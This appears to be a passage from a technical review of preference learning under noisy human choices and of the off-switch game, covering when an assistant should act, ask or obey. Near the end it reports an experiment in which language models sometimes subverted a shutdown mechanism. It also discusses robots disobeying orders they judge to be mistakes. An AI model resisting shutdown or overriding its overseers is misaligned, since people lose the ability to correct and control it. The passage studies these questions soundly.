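Response times also help to distinguish a small utility gap from carelessness. If Alice picks 20 over 18 in 73% of trials, aΔu must be 0.5. She may be hasty, with a = 1 and a gap of 0.5, or cautious, with a = 2 and a gap of 0.25. If she is cautious, she takes four times as long on average. This works only if everyone's impressions wander by the same amount per second. If one person's impressions are noisier than another's, the data no longer fix the unit of utility, because multiplying the gap, the level a and the wandering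 by five changes neither choices nor times.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that its method cannot, in general, adapt to the reward functions of unfamiliar people from their choices alone. Adding response times makes this possible if people follow the drift-diffusion model. But raters who compare chatbot answers spend much of their time reading, and Sawarni and colleagues note that the delay before a person starts to weigh the options can depend on the text.

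In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use response times more cautiously. They compare times only within a group, such as one rater's answers, and use only their order. If a rater answered one question faster than another, the model is trained to give the options in the faster question a larger gap in score. In simulations where groups differed in speed, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a Bradley-Terry model. Training on shuffled times did not produce this gain. But the simulated raters answered faster when the gap was larger, so it is not yet known how much real raters' times would help.

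### "Cannot tell" answers

An analyst can also let Alice decline to choose. A model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 combines the logit rule with a discernment threshold δ. Alice picks an option only if its apparent advantage exceeds δ, and otherwise says that she cannot tell. Her chances of picking x and of picking y are

$$P_x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\Delta u-\delta)}}, \qquad P_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(\Delta u+\delta)}}$$

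Write L(P) for the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Then L(P<sub>x</sub>) = β(Δu − δ) and L(P<sub>y</sub>) = −β(Δu + δ), so

$$\beta\,\Delta u = \frac{L(P_x)-L(P_y)}{2}, \qquad \beta\,\delta = -\frac{L(P_x)+L(P_y)}{2}$$

The answers still determine the utility gap and the threshold only relative to the noise. But dividing the first by the second cancels β and gives the gap as a multiple of the threshold.

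This can help with Alice's choices between 18 and 20 °C in the morning and between 21 and 23 °C in the evening, when she is half asleep. Suppose she answers as follows.

| | Picks the better option | Picks the worse option | Cannot tell | βΔu | βδ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Evening | 75% | 15% | 10% | 1.42 | 0.32 |

When she does choose, she favours the better option by five to one in both the morning and the evening. But the gap equals her threshold in the morning and is about 4.5 times her threshold in the evening. If the threshold is the same all day, her noise is about 3.5 times as large in the evening. She says "cannot tell" less often in the evening because her errors usually push the apparent advantage past the threshold. The comparison of noise levels fails if drowsiness also raises her threshold.

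Roger Davidson's model of 1970 treats the same answers differently. It keeps the odds of x against y at e<sup>βΔu</sup> and makes the chance of "cannot tell" proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

$$P_{\text{cannot tell}} = \nu\sqrt{P_x P_y}$$

In Davidson's model, ν measures how readily Alice declines to choose, not a threshold in units of utility. The model gives βΔu = log 5, or about 1.61, in both rows of the table. An analyst can sometimes tell whether this model or the threshold model fits better by asking Alice about several pairs under the same conditions, since βδ should stay constant across pairs in the threshold model and ν should stay constant in Davidson's.

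The choice of tie model matters to developers who train reward models on data with ties. Under Davidson's model, they can drop the ties without distorting the scores. Under Rao and Kupper's, dropping them would raise the morning gap from 1.10 to 1.61 and the evening gap from 1.42 to 1.61, so the smaller gap would grow more. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option would instead make the gaps too small, at 0.85 and 1.39.

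### Ratings against fixed standards

Comparisons tell us how two options differ, but not where either of them lies on a scale. Fang and colleagues fix the scale by asking whether a single answer is good enough to pass each of two standards, τ₁ and the higher τ₂. They assume that an answer's apparent quality is normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s, so the share of ratings that pass standard k is

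$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right)$$

Let z<sub>k</sub> be the point below which a share q<sub>k</sub> of the standard normal distribution lies. Then r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the standards are 0 and 1, 84.1% of ratings put an answer above 0, and 50% put it above 1. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If only 69.1% had put it above 0, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2.

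The unit of utility is now the distance between the two standards, so the standards must mean the same thing to everyone. If Alice calls a room "comfortable" only when her neighbour would call it "perfect", she will seem to like every temperature less than he does. One standard would not be enough, because if it is set at 0, a pass rate of 84.1% fits a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 as well as a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 5.

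In a simulation, Fang and colleagues' method recovered both the means and the spreads, which comparisons alone did not. They then trained reward models on four datasets in which raters disagreed. When trained on one of these datasets, a model with anchors chose the better answer in 80.4% of cases in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 73.2% for a model that fitted means and spreads without anchors. On another test, PPE-P, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. Anchored models also picked better answers in best-of-N selection, as judged by a separate reward model, and half of the anchor labels produced most of the gain.

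It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from separating quality from noise. The datasets had no ratings against fixed standards, so the researchers took the labels from another reward model or a language model acting as judge, and set the standards at chosen percentiles of its scores. The rival models did not get those labels, so some of the gain may come from the extra information about answer quality in them. The judge also gave each answer only one score, whereas the 84.1% in the example reflects a spread of human ratings.

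### Repeated questions

Asking the same people a question twice separates error from disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A over answer B. Each rater might have a 60% chance of choosing A, or 60% of raters might have a fixed preference for A and the rest for B. If asked again, raters would repeat their answer only 52% of the time in the first case (0.6² + 0.4²) and always in the second. But repetition can't show whether a rater who wavers is careless or finds the two answers almost equal.

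An analyst can estimate the relative size of the noise by asking the same question under different conditions. Suppose Alice picks 20 degrees over 18 in 84% of morning trials and 69% of evening trials. If both temperatures are worth as much to her in the evening as in the morning, the probit rule implies that her noise is twice as large in the evening. The analyst can correct her other evening choices by the same factor if the noise grows equally for all pairs.

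Both uses also require a rater's errors to be independent each time a question is repeated. A rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it will appear to have firm preferences.

### Prices

Money can supply the missing unit. Suppose Alice must pay a surcharge of c dollars a night for 20 °C, and each dollar is worth λ units of utility to her. Under the probit rule, she picks 20 over 18 with probability

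$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta u-\lambda c}{\sigma}\right)$$

The surcharge at which Alice picks each temperature half the time is Δu/λ, the value of the warmer room in dollars. Her choices at any other surcharge then give σ/λ, the noise in dollars. Two explanations of her original ten choices had seemed impossible to tell apart: a utility gap of 1 with noise of 2, and a gap of 5 with noise of 10. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility in both, a $1 surcharge separates them, because she would pick 20 in 50% of trials under the first and 66% under the second.

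With enough different prices, the analyst doesn't need the probit rule. Benkert and colleagues point out that a change in price should shift the whole distribution of net value by the same amount, without changing its shape. In the draughty room, with utility in dollars, Alice picks 18 in 80% of trials until a surcharge on it reaches 40 cents, and then never picks it. She picks 20 in the other 20% of trials until a discount on 18 reaches $2.10. From these two prices, the analyst can recover both margins and their weighted average, which correctly puts 20 ahead by 10 cents even though the errors are lopsided.

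This works only if Alice's errors don't depend on the price and each extra dollar matters to her as much as the last. Prices also aren't enough to compare how much something matters to different people. If Alice is rich and her neighbour is poor, she may offer more for a two-degree change even if it matters less to her than to her neighbour.

### Choosing the next question

An analyst who can ask only a few questions will want the most informative ones, and which those are depends on the noise model. Suppose he has two equally likely hypotheses about Alice's utilities for 16, 18 and 20 °C. Under hypothesis A, they are 0, 2.5 and 3. Under hypothesis B, they are 0, 0.7 and 0.2. He can ask her to compare 18 with 20, where the hypotheses disagree about which is better, or 16 with 20, where they agree that 20 is better but disagree about how much. The table shows how many bits of information he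 can expect each question to give him about which hypothesis is true. One bit would be enough to identify it with certainty.

| How Alice chooses | 18 against 20 | 16 against 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0 |
| Logit, β = 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Logit, β = 1 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Threshold δ = 1, may say "cannot tell" | 0 | 1 |

If she is precise, he should ask about 18 and 20. If she is noisy, the gap of 0.5 under either hypothesis is too small for him to learn much from one answer, and he learns four times as much by asking about 16 and 20. If she has a threshold of 1, she will say "cannot tell" about 18 and 20 under either hypothesis. This is why the wrong β led Ghosal and colleagues' program to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. The best question also depends on what other data he collects. Response times make easy questions more useful, and Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's method needs comparisons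 with a common reference option.

The situations in which someone is observed matter even if she makes no random errors. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Needless treatment carries a loss of c, and failing to treat a real heart attack carries a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, her expected loss is c(1 − q) if she treats and (1 − c)q if she doesn't, so she treats exactly when q is at least c. An observer who knows q for each patient can find c from the value of q at which her decisions switch.

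If every test were perfectly accurate, q would always be 0 or 1, and every sensible doctor would make the same decisions whatever her c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in such a case no method can estimate c reliably, however many patients the observer sees. When there is uncertainty, he can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most α, after

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{d\,\varepsilon}$$

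patients, where d is roughly the density of cases near the doctor's threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and 74 patients are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, he needs 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

Uncertain cases can reveal c even if the doctor ignores some of the evidence. If she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, he can calculate q from those two measurements, and the number of patients given by the same formula is still enough. If he doesn't know what she ignores, he can still recover c under some further conditions, but halving the error may take about four times as many patients instead of twice as many. Both results rest on the normative assumption that she makes the best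 use of whatever evidence she considers.

The observer also has to know the true probabilities and assume that she does. Suppose her c is 0.2, so she regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as needless treatment, but she overestimates small risks by a factor of two. She will start treating at a true risk of 10%, and the observer will conclude that she regards it as nine times as bad. The theorem also doesn't allow for random errors. If she treats a patient with a 30% risk and sends home one with a 40% risk, no value of c fits both decisions, so the observer needs a noise model.

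If the observer could choose which cases to ask the doctor about, each answer could halve the range of possible values for c, and four answers would locate it to within 0.05. But if her first answer were a mistake, the search would continue in the wrong half of the range, and later answers could not correct it. People may also judge a described case differently from one they face, which Laidlaw and Russell give as another reason to observe real decisions.

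## When an assistant should act, and when it should ask

The observers in the last section asked questions to learn. An assistant also has to decide what to do while its estimate is still uncertain. Suppose the program that runs Alice's heating has found a new schedule, x, that may suit her better than the current one, o. It can switch to x at once, keep o, or show her x and let her decide. If she never erred, letting her decide would always be at least as good as the other two options. Because she does err, the best option depends on how often she errs, and therefore on the noise model.

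### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. Acting at once amounts to disabling the off switch, because the human gets no chance to intervene. The robot aims only to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is.

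If the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. She will stop the robot only when the action is bad, so the robot loses nothing by giving her the chance. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good. It would not hold if a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggered the switch, because that would carry no information about what she wants.

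A robot has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's view on whether to stop is nearly worthless, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Most cases fall between this one and a human who never errs, and the robot has to weigh its own doubt against the human's error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

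### What Alice's decision is worth

Let g be the utility gap u(x) − u(o), and suppose that the assistant's posterior for g is normal with mean m and variance v. When Alice compares the schedules, her impression of each has its own independent normal error with standard deviation σ. (In this section σ is the noise on one option, so the noise in the comparison is √2 σ.) She picks x if its apparent advantage w, which is g plus the error in the comparison, is positive. To the assistant, w is normal with mean m and variance

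$$S^2 = v + 2\sigma^2$$

If we measure utility from the present schedule, keeping o is worth 0 and switching at once is worth m. Letting Alice decide yields g when w is positive and 0 otherwise. Only a share v/S² of the variation in w comes from g, so an assistant that knew w would estimate g as

$$m + \frac{v}{S^2}\,(w-m)$$

Alice picks x with probability Φ(m/S). If we count w − m when she picks x and zero when she doesn't, the average is Sφ(m/S). The value of letting her decide is therefore

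$$V = m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{S}\right) + \frac{v}{S}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{S}\right)$$

Benavoli and colleagues derive an equivalent formula in their paper on the off-switch game. The table uses the formula with m = 1 and v = 4, so switching at once is worth 1.

| Noise σ | Chance that she picks x | Value of letting her decide | Best estimate of g if she refuses x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 1.40 | −1.28 |
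| 1 | 66% | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 61% | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.92 | +0.20 |
| Very large | 50% | 0.50 | +1.00 |

The assistant should ask if σ is below about 2.35 and switch to x at once if it is above. Asking leads to a different result from switching at once only when Alice refuses x, so asking is better exactly when her refusal would convince the assistant that x is worse than o. The last column shows that a refusal is barely enough to do this at σ = 2. At σ = 3, the assistant would still expect x to be better by 0.20 after a refusal, so keeping o would go against its own best estimate.

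Greater doubt has the opposite effect and makes asking more valuable. If v is 16 instead of 4, letting Alice decide is worth 1.65 even at σ = 3. With v at 4 and σ at 3, an assistant that left out the factor of 2 in front of σ² would value asking at 1.04, and would ask when it should act. Benavoli and colleagues include the factor in their formula.

Questions also take up Alice's time. If each one lowers her utility by 0.1, the assistant should still ask at σ = 1 but not at σ = 2. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when questions carry a penalty, an assistant that is certain of her utilities never asks, even if she never errs. They define the penalty as a fraction of the size of u(o), which is awkward because the zero point of utility is arbitrary.

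An assistant that asks must also choose what to propose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes one strategy, which is to propose whatever the person is most likely to accept. The paper calls this strategy "corporate" because it leads to many exchanges, from which companies that charge for each use profit, but still counts it among the best strategies in principle. It can favour a small, safe improvement over a larger but riskier one. Suppose Alice never errs, and the assistant could propose a schedule with m = 0.5 and v = 0.04 instead of x. She would accept it 99% of the time, compared with 69% for x, but proposing it is worth only 0.50, compared with 1.40 for x.

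### Learning from choices before deciding

In the original game, the robot's uncertainty is given in advance. Benavoli and colleagues instead derive it from a record of the human's choices. They treat the problem as a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and the other must infer it from a message. The human's private information is her utility function and her errors, and her message is a set of noisy choices. The assistant fits a Gaussian process to these choices, then acts, keeps the current option, or lets her decide. The paper's main proposition covers four cases.

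| | The assistant is certain of her utilities | The assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Asking is as good as the best alternative | Asking is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Asking is never optimal | Asking is optimal if the formula gives it at least the value of acting and of keeping o |

Suppose an assistant is certain that x is better by 1 and knows that Alice's σ is 2. It values acting at 1 but asking at 0.64, because Alice would pick x only 64% of the time. The calculation is the same whether or not its certainty is justified. So if people err, an assistant will ask only if it has some doubt about their utilities. But doubt is not always enough, since at σ = 3 the assistant in the first table was in doubt and still did better to act.

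In a second version, Alice has a discernment threshold δ and may answer that she cannot tell which option is better. The value of asking then depends on which option the assistant takes when she cannot tell, and Benavoli and colleagues subtract a penalty of at most δ for her indecision. A cautious assistant asks only if the lower of the two possible values is at least as good as both acting at once and keeping o, and a lenient one asks if the higher value is. With m = 1, v = 4 and δ = 1, Alice cannot tell 34% of the time. Before the penalty, asking is worth 1.30 if the assistant keeps o in those cases and 1.33 if it switches. The two values are close because she is undecided only when the options differ little. If the penalty applies only when she cannot tell, it would have to exceed 0.87 to make the cautious assistant act at once.

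Benavoli and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that doubt is necessary in this version as well. If the assistant is certain that the gap is larger than δ, Alice will always choose correctly, so the assistant loses nothing by asking.

They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process, generated 30 noisy choices with σ = 1, and gave the choices to four assistants. One used only the best estimate of the utility function. The others used Laplace's method, expectation propagation and the exact skewed posterior. The assistant that used only the best estimate never asked, as the proposition implies. The other three made fairly similar decisions, and those based on the exact posterior came closest to the optimal ones. A rough measure of uncertainty may therefore be good enough for deciding when to ask, although Laplace's method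 did badly when programs used it to choose informative questions.

Benavoli and colleagues take this as a reason not to build assistants on neural networks that output only a point estimate. Many reward models for training language models are of this kind. But the simulation counted how often each assistant asked, so it doesn't show how much utility an assistant loses by never asking.

### When the noise estimate is wrong

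An assistant that overestimates Alice's noise will overrule sound decisions, and one that underestimates it will follow her mistakes. Suppose again that m = 1 and v = 4, and that her σ is 1 but the assistant assumes 3. It values asking at 0.92, so it switches at once and gets an average of 1, when asking would have given 1.26. She would have refused x 34% of the time, and in those cases x is worse by 0.75 on average. If her σ is 3 but the assistant assumes 1, it expects 1.26 from asking but gets 0.92, when switching at once would have given 1. Overestimating the noise loses more in this example, but if her answers were completely random, an assistant that trusted them would lose 0.50 compared with switching at once.

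This calculation holds m and v fixed, but the assistant learned both from her choices, using an assumed σ. Suppose it also fits the kernel's variance to those choices, which determine only the ratio of utility to noise. If it assumes a σ twice as large, m doubles and v quadruples. The values of asking and acting both double, so the decision stays the same.

A wrong σ therefore does harm in two situations. One is when something other than the choices, such as a fixed prior, sets the scale of utility. The other is when Alice answers the assistant more or less carefully than she made the recorded choices. For example, suppose the assistant learned her utilities from alert morning choices with σ = 1, then asks her a question at midnight, when her σ is 3. Its posterior is right before she answers, but if it still assumes σ = 1, it will trust her answer too much.

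Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, find a similar pattern in a game where a human gives a robot an order in every round. The robot treats each order as evidence of what she wants and may disobey. If it acts on the mean of its posterior over her utilities, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if she sometimes errs. But its prior fixes the scale of utility, so misjudging her rationality coefficient can change what it does. This mistake doesn't change the actions of a robot that adopts whichever utilities make her orders most likely, because a wrong coefficient only rescales those utilities. That robot also obeys her first order if any utilities could make that order the best one.

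This seems to recommend the single best estimate that Benavoli and colleagues warn against, but the two games differ. In the game of Milli and colleagues, the robot always receives an order, so it never has to decide whether to ask. In the off-switch game, a robot immune to a wrong coefficient in this way would still never let the human decide.

Leaving out something the human cares about can do more damage than a wrong coefficient. Suppose Alice rejects the new schedule because the boiler would wake her baby. An assistant that considers only temperatures and fuel bills will treat her refusal as an error. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

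Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally, and for each one checks whether utilities estimated from that order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If they often would have led it to act differently, the robot's model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

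### Forced choices between incomparable options

Alice may also seem to make a mistake when she hasn't. Suppose she cares about both comfort and the fuel bill, but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If one schedule is more comfortable and the other is cheaper, the two may be *incomparable* for her. For most preference datasets, she would still have to give an answer.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models what happens next. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the advantages of x over o in comfort and in cost. Each time someone forces her to choose, Alice gives comfort a weight that varies around t with standard deviation τ, and gives cost the rest. Her chance of picking x is then approximately

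$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1+(1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right)$$

This is the probit rule with varying noise, and the noise is greatest when the two aims conflict. Suppose t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. If x is better by 2 in comfort and worse by 1.8 in cost, its weighted advantage is 0.1 and Alice picks it 60% of the time. If x is better by 0.2 in comfort and costs the same, it has the same weighted advantage, but she picks it almost every time. The denominator behaves like a distance between the options, so this is a special case of the moderate utility model.

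An assistant that sees only Alice's forced choices will conclude that she is erratic, although she has made no mistakes. If it is also certain of her utilities, the main proposition implies that it will never let her decide. The paper's remedy is to let her say that she cannot choose, and to learn a separate utility function for each aim. Asking a person who makes no errors is then never worse on both aims than acting or keeping o.

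That guarantee is weaker than the original because asking can be "never worse on both aims" without being the best choice. When comfort and cost conflict, the assistant has no overall ranking of its own actions either. The paper predicts, but does not prove, that the assistant would ask more often, since two utility functions are harder to estimate than one. The remedy does stop the assistant from mistaking a hard trade-off for carelessness, which would be a poor reason to take the decision away from her.

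### What the game takes for granted

The signalling game assumes that the human and the assistant share a prior over her utility functions and both know σ, which Benavoli and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice. An assistant whose prior is confident but wrong most needs correcting, yet it is the least likely to ask. Suppose the assistant believes that x is better for Alice by 1, with a variance of only 0.25, when x is actually worse by 1. If Alice's σ is 1, the assistant expects a gain of 0.80 from asking and 1 from switching to x at once, so it switches and she loses 1. If it had asked, she would have chosen x by mistake 24% of the time, for an average loss of 0.24.

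Designers could make an assistant less certain than its evidence warrants, and Benavoli and colleagues suggest looking for priors that favour asking when the stakes are high. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater for robots with more actions to choose from.

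The game also assumes that the human and the assistant have the same beliefs about the world. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption, and Benavoli and his co-authors acknowledge in their later paper that the guarantees fail without it. Suppose Alice never errs but expects a mild night, while the assistant has seen a forecast of frost. If she refuses a warmer schedule, her refusal reflects her belief about the weather as well as her wants, so the assistant may serve her better by ignoring it. Different beliefs can also be a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly may need an off switch, because the person may know something the robot doesn't.

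A more basic objection is that these results assume an assistant whose only aim is to maximise Alice's utility, and don't explain how to build one. The later paper cites a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

In response, the paper proposes that a shutdown command should take absolute priority over every other aim. A large fixed bonus for obeying would not be enough, because if obeying were worth 100 and each completed task were worth 1, an assistant with 101 tasks left would do better to resist. Under this rule, the assistant compares options by their usefulness only if they comply equally well with the command. The paper does not settle how to build this into a real system.

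The rule also assumes that people don't make mistakes when they give a shutdown command, so it leaves the noise estimate out of this one decision. The car would therefore stop if the toddler pressed the off switch. The paper answers that the surroundings must make stopping safe, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.
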